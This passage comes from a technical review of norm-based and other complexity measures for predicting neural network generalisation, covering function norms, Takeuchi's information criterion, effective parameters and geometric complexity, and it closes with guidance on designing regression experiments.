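Zhang and Louis also proved that, if a network's function doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, a change of training schedule can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. A run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has a counterpart whose learning rate grows exponentially and whose weight decay follows a matching schedule. The two runs compute exactly the same function at every step, but the second run's weights at step t are α^(−t) times as large, for some α slightly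 below 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, α can be 0.9998, so after 25,000 steps the second network's norm is about 150 times that of the first. When Zhang and Louis tried this on MNIST, path norms rose by many orders of magnitude and the test error barely changed.

Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond to the optimiser when the optimiser changes the function a network learns. They object to measures that change by large factors while the predictions and the test error stay almost the same. They recommend that anyone proposing a measure report how it responds to the learning rate, the optimiser and the difficulty of the data, and they expect measures of the function to be more stable than measures of the weights.

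### Measuring the outputs

Cheng and colleagues compared the parameter norm with a norm of the function the network computes. To calculate this function norm, they took the network's raw class scores on a fixed set of inputs, subtracted each input's average score, and took the square root of the sum of squares. The function norm stays the same when the weights are rescaled or otherwise changed without changing the function.

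The experiments varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum for each architecture and included only networks whose training loss was at most 0.01. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure put in the wrong order among networks pooled from several architectures.

| Pool | Networks | Parameter norm | Path norm | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two architectures, each with and without batch normalisation | 152 | 39.4% | 47.2% | 12.0% |
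| The same, trained with two optimisers | 309 | 37.1% | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Three architectures with batch normalisation, two datasets | 88 | 15.9% | 21.9% | 16.2% |
| Three architectures, each with and without batch normalisation, two datasets | 223 | 46.3% | 52.5% | 10.2% |

The function norm performed consistently across all four pools. The parameter norm did about as well when every network had batch normalisation, but was close to chance in the largest mixture. Its 46.3% there corresponds to a tau of 0.07, the same as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which also mixed many kinds of network.

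Part of the function norm's success may come from how Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap. They use the difference in cross-entropy loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues use the difference in the share of wrong labels. When a classifier is confidently wrong, its loss is roughly the margin by which the wrong class's output exceeds the correct one's. If a network mislabels 8% of the test images by an average margin of 5, these images add about 0.4 to the test loss. Doubling all the outputs doubles the function norm and raises this contribution to about 0.8, but every predicted label stays the same. A larger function norm can therefore go with a larger gap in loss without more mistakes. This link does not carry over directly to regression, where doubling the outputs changes the predictions themselves.

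### Takeuchi's information criterion

Statisticians have an older formula for the gap, published by Takeuchi in 1976, which does not involve the norm at all. For n training examples and a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, it estimates

$$\text{gap}\approx\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big)$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and C is the average, over the examples, of each example's gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The trace of H⁻¹C acts as an effective number of parameters. In linear regression with five weights and correctly specified noise, H and C are equal and the trace is 5, so with 100 examples the expected gap is 0.05. If the real noise variance is twice what the loss assumes, C is twice H and the estimated gap doubles to 0.1.

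*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures and four datasets. The classical derivation assumes a single best setting of the weights, which neural networks generally lack because different weights can compute the same function. Naganuma and colleagues showed that the assumptions hold close to the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move. In their experiments, the criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap near that regime, and the correlation disappeared outside it.

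Computing the matrices exactly is rarely possible. It would take nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small network, so Naganuma and colleagues used approximations, such as keeping only the diagonal entries. They also used the criterion to stop unpromising runs early while searching for good training settings, and it discarded fewer promising runs than the usual rule, which is based on held-out loss. They used the ratio of parameters to examples as a sign that a network is close to the lazy regime, though they admit this is not sufficient evidence.

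The criterion also has a problem with networks that overfit. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) argues that the size of C relative to H cannot be estimated from the training data alone for these networks. In the extreme case, a regression network reproduces every training target. The gradient of each example's squared error is then zero, so C is zero on the training data and the estimated gap is zero whatever the test error.

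### With the architecture and optimiser fixed

Defenders of the norm can point to the same data from Cheng and colleagues, analysed one architecture and optimiser at a time. The table again shows the share of wrongly ordered pairs. The last row is a vision transformer with layer normalisation, trained with AdamW, and the other rows are convolutional networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

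| Architecture | Parameter norm, normalised | Function norm, normalised | Parameter norm, not normalised | Function norm, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.0% | 25.7% | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| VGG13 | 18.2% | 24.1% | 46.7% | 13.1% |
| WideResNet | 11.2% | 10.9% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Vision transformer | 13.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% | 17.2% |

Among normalised networks of one kind, the parameter norm is a good guide to generalisation. Its error rates correspond to a tau between 0.64 and 0.78, and it did better than the function norm on ResNet18 and VGG13. Cheng and colleagues suggest that gradient descent with weight decay keeps the weights of different layers in balance, which limits how much rescaling can distort the norm.

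That explanation does not fit the right half of the table. The layers of an unnormalised ReLU network can also be rescaled against each other, and weight decay should remove that imbalance too, yet the norm did much worse there. The norm of a normalised layer may instead reflect the learning rate and weight decay, not the function. If stronger decay both shrinks the norm and improves generalisation by changing the direction of the weights more at each step, the norm will rank the networks well for the same reason that it ranked strong above weak decay in the four-network example. The published figures do not separate the results by setting, so they can't confirm this. The norm could still help someone choose among runs of one network, as long as the same settings vary in the same way.

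Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether sharpness and complexity together explain differences in generalisation that neither explains alone. They compared only pairs in which one network was lower on both measures, and defined the error rate as how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. When they measured sharpness by changing the weights by random amounts of about half their size, the parameter norm had low error rates even without normalisation, at 3.4% for ResNet18 and 3.0% for VGG13. The rates stayed near 40% for the unnormalised WideResNet and vision transformer, and near 30% in three of the four pools. When the function norm replaced the parameter norm, the rates in the pools were between 2.1% and 6.6%.

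These rates look better than the single-measure rates partly because the method leaves out the pairs on which the two measures disagree. Suppose two measures each misorder 20% of pairs, independently of each other. They agree on 68% of the pairs, and only 6% of those are in the wrong order. The method makes no prediction for the other 32%, so a low rate shows that two measures are reliable when they agree, but not how to choose between networks when they disagree.

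## What do small regression experiments show, and how should one be designed?

Nearly all the networks in these rankings classify images. Bounds for classifiers usually divide the norm by the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the highest other score, so that scaling up all the outputs leaves the bound unchanged. Regression has no such margin, because the size of the outputs is part of what the network has to learn. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) compares measures on a public benchmark of trained image networks, scoring each by how much information it gives about the generalisation gap once the training settings are known. The measure with the highest average score on the held-out tasks uses the distance from an image to the nearest change of class, which also has no counterpart in regression.

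In regression, an experimenter can choose the true function and add noise of known variance σ², and so know in advance the lowest test error any model can reach. With one input, the total change of slope also gives the norm the true function requires. For example, one full sine wave of height 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 has a total slope change of about 25, and four waves on the same interval have about 400.

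### Networks of growing width

Wang and colleagues, whose formulas relate test error to norm in linear and random-feature models, also trained two-layer networks in which both layers learn. The task lies between regression and classification. They took 4,000 MNIST images, randomly corrupted 20% of the labels, and fitted the labels under squared loss. Each network trained for 2,000 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.95, and the settings they list include no weight decay. They repeated every width ten times. The test loss showed double descent as the width grew, and the four measures they computed behaved differently:

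| Measure | Narrow networks | Wide networks | Test loss plotted against the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | rises with width | keeps rising, more slowly | still double descent |
| Squared distance from initialisation | rises | falls slightly, then seems to rise | no useful relation for wide networks |
| Spectral complexity | rises | keeps rising | still double descent |
| Path norm | rises | falls | U-shaped for narrow networks, almost a rising straight line for wide ones |

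They concluded that the path norm is the best complexity measure for these networks, because test loss varies with it much as it does with the weight norm in random-feature models. The pattern was similar with 10% and 30% of the labels corrupted, but test loss peaked higher when more labels were corrupted.

Some of these trends exist before training starts. Wang and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. For 784 pixels and ten outputs, leaving out the biases, this gives the following expected values for untrained networks:

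| Hidden units | Squared parameter norm | Path norm (squared-weight version) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 196 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 899 | 17 |

The squared norm of untrained networks grows thirtyfold with width. Without weight decay, training removes little of this starting norm, so the steady rise that Wang and colleagues measured may largely come from the initialisation. Consistent with this, the distance from initialisation, which subtracts the starting weights, fell slightly in wide networks. The path norm of untrained networks also rises and then falls with width, peaking near 89 hidden units. Trained path norms may be much larger than these starting values, so the initialisation need not explain their relation to test loss. Recording every measure before and after training would show how much the initialisation contributes.

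### Learning a sum of squares

Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping $\mathbf{x} \mapsto \sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2$*, chose a target whose structure they knew completely. Each of the d inputs is uniform between −1 and 1, the target is the sum of their squares, and there is no noise. They compared two ReLU networks with two hidden layers:

- The dense network connects every unit to every unit in the next layer and has 50 hidden units per input in each layer.
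- The sparse network applies one small network to each input separately and adds up the results. It is a special case of the dense network, with most of the weights set to zero.

For each d from 4 to 60, the experiment used 100,000 examples, with 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. Each network was trained with four random seeds, keeping the weights from the pass over the training data with the lowest validation loss. The sparse network had almost no generalisation gap. The dense network had a large one, and its test loss grew roughly as d to the power 3.6. Sums of fourth powers and of cosines gave the same ordering of the two networks.

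The path norm of the dense network grew as d to the power 1.1. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute weights, the squared weights or the path norm, and each penalty slowed the growth of the test loss. The table uses their fitted exponents to show how much the loss grows when the number of inputs doubles. The networks learned the average of the squares, so the last column gives the growth on that scale.

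| Penalty | Growth in test loss, sum of squares | Growth in test loss, average of squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 times | 3.1 times |
| Squared weights | 8 times | 2.1 times |
| Absolute weights | 6 times | 1.4 times |
| Path norm | 4 times | 1.1 times |

With the path-norm penalty, the path norm stayed almost constant as d grew. It belongs to the network for the average, so it should be compared with the loss for the average, which was also almost constant, although the loss for the sum still quadrupled at each doubling. Without a penalty, both the path norm and the loss for the average rose. The match is still imperfect, because the average of many squares varies less around its mean as d grows, so a model that always predicts the mean has half the error when d doubles.

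The penalty also reduced the amount of data needed. Zhang and colleagues estimated, very roughly by their own account, that the number of examples required for a given accuracy grows with the number of inputs d as d^4.5 without a penalty and as d^2.5 with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Doubling the number of inputs would then require about 23 times as many examples without the penalty and 6 times as many with it.

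In another test, with 20 inputs and 1,000 examples, they copied a trained sparse network into the dense one and continued training. The test loss was far lower than when the dense network started from random weights, although the gap remained wider than in the sparse network. So the dense network could represent a much better solution than the one it had found when trained from random weights.

These results are better evidence for penalising the weights than for using the parameter norm as a measure. Zhang and colleagues tracked the path norm, not the parameter norm, and chose the penalty coefficients by test loss, which slightly favours the penalised runs. Increasing d also changes the target and the network's width, so there are several possible reasons why the path norm and test loss grow together.

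### Large weights on a few examples

Sharpness ranked the image networks of Jiang and colleagues by generalisation better than the parameter norm did, but in a small regression experiment by Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), penalising the norm worked better than relying on flat minima. Their paper, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, uses the fact that gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the largest curvature of the loss is at most 2/η, so large steps lead to flat minima. A two-layer ReLU network trained with large steps and no penalty had a mean squared error of about 1.105, compared with about 0.055 with a squared-norm penalty.

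In the unpenalised network, many units had large weights but were active on very few examples, a pattern called neural shattering. Flatness does not prevent this, because the curvature along a unit's output weight is the unit's squared activation averaged over the training examples. With a step size of 0.1, that average can be at most 20. A unit equally active on all 1,000 examples can therefore reach an activation of about 4.5, while a unit active on one example can reach 141. When the inputs have many dimensions, it is easy to find a direction that isolates a few examples.

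Liang and colleagues proved that this makes learning slow. For functions that flat minima can produce, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than about n to the power −2/(d + 1), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. With nine inputs, halving the error would take at least 32 times as much data. This exponential slowdown does not occur for networks with small norms. In this experiment, penalising the norm gave a much better fit than favouring flat minima. Because the experiment compares two training methods, it does not show that the norm predicts which networks generalise better when all are trained by the same method.

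### Effective parameters and input gradients

In regression, the effective number of parameters has a direct link to the gap. If the noise has variance σ² and the test uses the training inputs with fresh noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{training error}]=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\times\text{effective number of parameters}$$

A model that reproduces all n training targets has n effective parameters. Its training error is zero, and its test error at the same inputs is 2σ², half from the noise it fitted in the training targets and half from the noise in the new targets.

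Zhou and Landsittel estimated this quantity for one-hidden-layer networks with sigmoid units, using 200 examples. The outcomes were zeros and ones drawn independently of the inputs, so there was nothing to learn. These are their results for four normally distributed inputs:

| Hidden units | Actual parameters | Effective parameters, penalty 0.01 | Effective parameters, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
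| 2 | 13 | 19.3 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 31 | 49.7 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 61 | 100.0 | 39.1 |

With the weaker penalty, the effective number of parameters exceeds the actual number. This is probably because the network uses the outcomes to choose its features as well as to weight them, and flipping an outcome between 0 and 1 is a large change. An alternative estimate from cross-validation was much less stable. For the largest network with the weaker penalty, it was 227.5 with a standard error of 28.9, while the other estimate was 100.0 with a standard error of 2.1.

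The main drawback is the amount of computation. Changing the 200 outcomes one at a time, with 100 repetitions, takes 20,000 training runs for one estimate. Zhou and Landsittel mostly changed 20 at a time, which takes 1,000. In regression one can instead add a little random noise to all the targets at once and refit, as in the original method. Zhou and Landsittel did not compare their estimates with parameter norms, so their study does not show which would rank networks better.

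Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, proposed geometric complexity, the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its input:

$$\mathrm{GC}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2$$

One measure is the squared norm of the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, averaged over the training points. For a linear model, this equals the squared norm of the weights, whatever the inputs. For a ReLU network, it is the average squared slope of the linear pieces, weighted by the number of training points in each piece. Rescaling the weights does not change it if the network still computes the same function.

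In their regression experiment, they trained a large ReLU network on ten points from a parabola. The network started close to the zero function and its curve gradually became more complex, but the curve stayed about as short as the training error at each stage allowed. When slopes are gentle, a short curve also has a low average squared slope. The evidence on test loss comes from an image network trained on CIFAR-10. As the network's width increased, geometric complexity followed the same double descent as the test loss, and plotting the two against each other gave a noisy U-shape.

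Geometric complexity measures steepness, while the smallest parameter norm measures mostly bending, so they can rank functions differently. In the earlier example, the true function is flat and the targets are alternately 0.1 above and below it at 11 points. The curve that joins them has slopes of +2 and −2, a geometric complexity of 4 and a representation cost of 36. The straight line y = 10x has a geometric complexity of 100 and a representation cost of 20. The noisy zigzag is therefore simpler than the line by geometric complexity but more complex by norm. Geometric complexity also doesn't measure what the curve does between training points, where a regression network often makes its largest errors.

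### Setting up the experiment

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one input is a good starting point, because there is an exact formula for its smallest norm. The experiment should use at least two target functions, one with few bends and one that oscillates rapidly. In many published examples, a network with a small norm can represent the target. An experimenter who uses only such targets may conclude that small norms generalise well, when the result depends on the target.

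Penalty weight, width, initial scale and sample size should each vary separately:

| Factor | What to hold fixed | What else changes if one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | data, width and starting weights | the random starting point |
| Width | scale of the starting function | the starting norm |
| Initial scale | penalty weight and training time | how far the features move |
| Sample size | number of training steps | the length of training |

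With five values for each factor and 20 random seeds, this takes 400 runs per true function. The experimenter should then calculate Kendall's tau within each factor, as Jiang and colleagues did, because a pooled tau can be high even if the norm only reflects which penalty a network received. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes their per-setting average as only a partial remedy.

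The range of penalties matters as much as the grouping. In the earlier example of a single ridge coefficient, the five shrinkage factors from 1 to 0 give a tau of −0.7 between norm and test error, but five factors between 1 and 0.8 would give +1. The penalties tested should therefore extend well beyond the best one on both sides, and a plot of test error against norm should accompany the tau.

It also matters whether tau compares the norm with the test error or with the gap. In ridge regression, a stronger penalty lowers the norm. It also lowers the effective number of parameters, and therefore the expected gap at the training inputs. Varying the penalty thus gives a tau of 1 between norm and expected gap, even if the strongest penalties make the predictions poor. Reporting test error as well keeps the experimenter from mistaking underfitting for good generalisation.

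**Initial scale.** *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) shows that the scale of the starting weights alone can have a large effect on excess error. In its experiment, two-layer ReLU networks with 64 hidden units were trained on 50 examples with 128 inputs each, drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. The excess error was U-shaped in the initial scale. If this scale changes along with the width, the experimenter may attribute an effect of the initialisation to the width or the final norm.

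A simulation in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) used between 250 and 5,000 examples, with 20 repetitions. Each batch contained a tenth of the data, so every run took the same number of steps, and the generalisation gap fell as 1/√n. The penalty weight was fixed at 0.1. If the training error is an average, the penalty that corresponds to a fixed prior shrinks as 1/n, so a constant penalty becomes relatively stronger as the data grow. Running the experiment with both a constant penalty and one that shrinks as 1/n prevents smaller weights from being attributed to more data when the penalty caused them.

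**Seeds and test points.** With ten networks, a measure unrelated to test error typically has a tau of about 0.25 in either direction by chance. With 100 networks, this falls to about 0.07. The test error is also uncertain. For the robot arm, MacKay plotted each network's error on one set of 200 test points against its error on another 200 from the same distribution, and the two sets often disagreed about which network was better. A good measure could therefore look poor if it were compared with the error on only one set.

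Knowing the true function removes most of this uncertainty. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and two networks have excess errors of 0.05 and 0.10. On 200 noisy test points, each measured error has a standard error of about 0.1, twice the difference between the networks. Comparing the predictions with the true function instead of noisy targets reduces the standard errors to about 0.005 and 0.01. With one input variable, a fine grid of test points makes them negligible.

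Before measuring the norm of a ReLU network with unpenalised biases, the experimenter should rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. If the network has one input, summing the sizes of the fitted curve's slope changes also removes the contribution of units that cancel. Without these steps, a network may look complex only because its layers' weights started at different scales. Sigmoid networks do not allow this rescaling, so it is better to report each layer's norm separately.

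Even small problems can need very long training runs, because weight decay acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty weight. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) trained a network of 1,000 units on nine points for two million steps, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. This is 20 times 1/(ηλ). By the end, the units had gathered into groups, and directions within each group differed by at most 0.045 degrees.

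Training should continue until both the norm and the predictions on a grid have stopped changing, because the predictions may keep changing after the norm settles. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* reports a run with 200 units, large starting weights and four training points from a function with two bends. The loss reached its minimum after 447 passes, and the sizes of the units levelled off near pass 16,000. The units' directions continued to align until the run ended at pass 80,000, and the fitted curve kept approaching the true one. Stopping at pass 447 could suggest that the penalty does not help, and stopping at pass 16,000 could overstate the test error of a network with this norm.

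Experiments should compare every measure with validation error, the error on a few held-out examples, since practitioners would otherwise use that. A tau of 0.6 for a norm is less impressive if validation error reaches 0.9 on the same networks. The norm's one advantage is that it needs no held-out data. With 50 examples, for instance, a fair comparison would therefore use the norm to choose among networks trained on all 50, and validation error to choose among networks trained on 40 and tested on the other 10. The experimenter can then measure both chosen networks' error against the true function.
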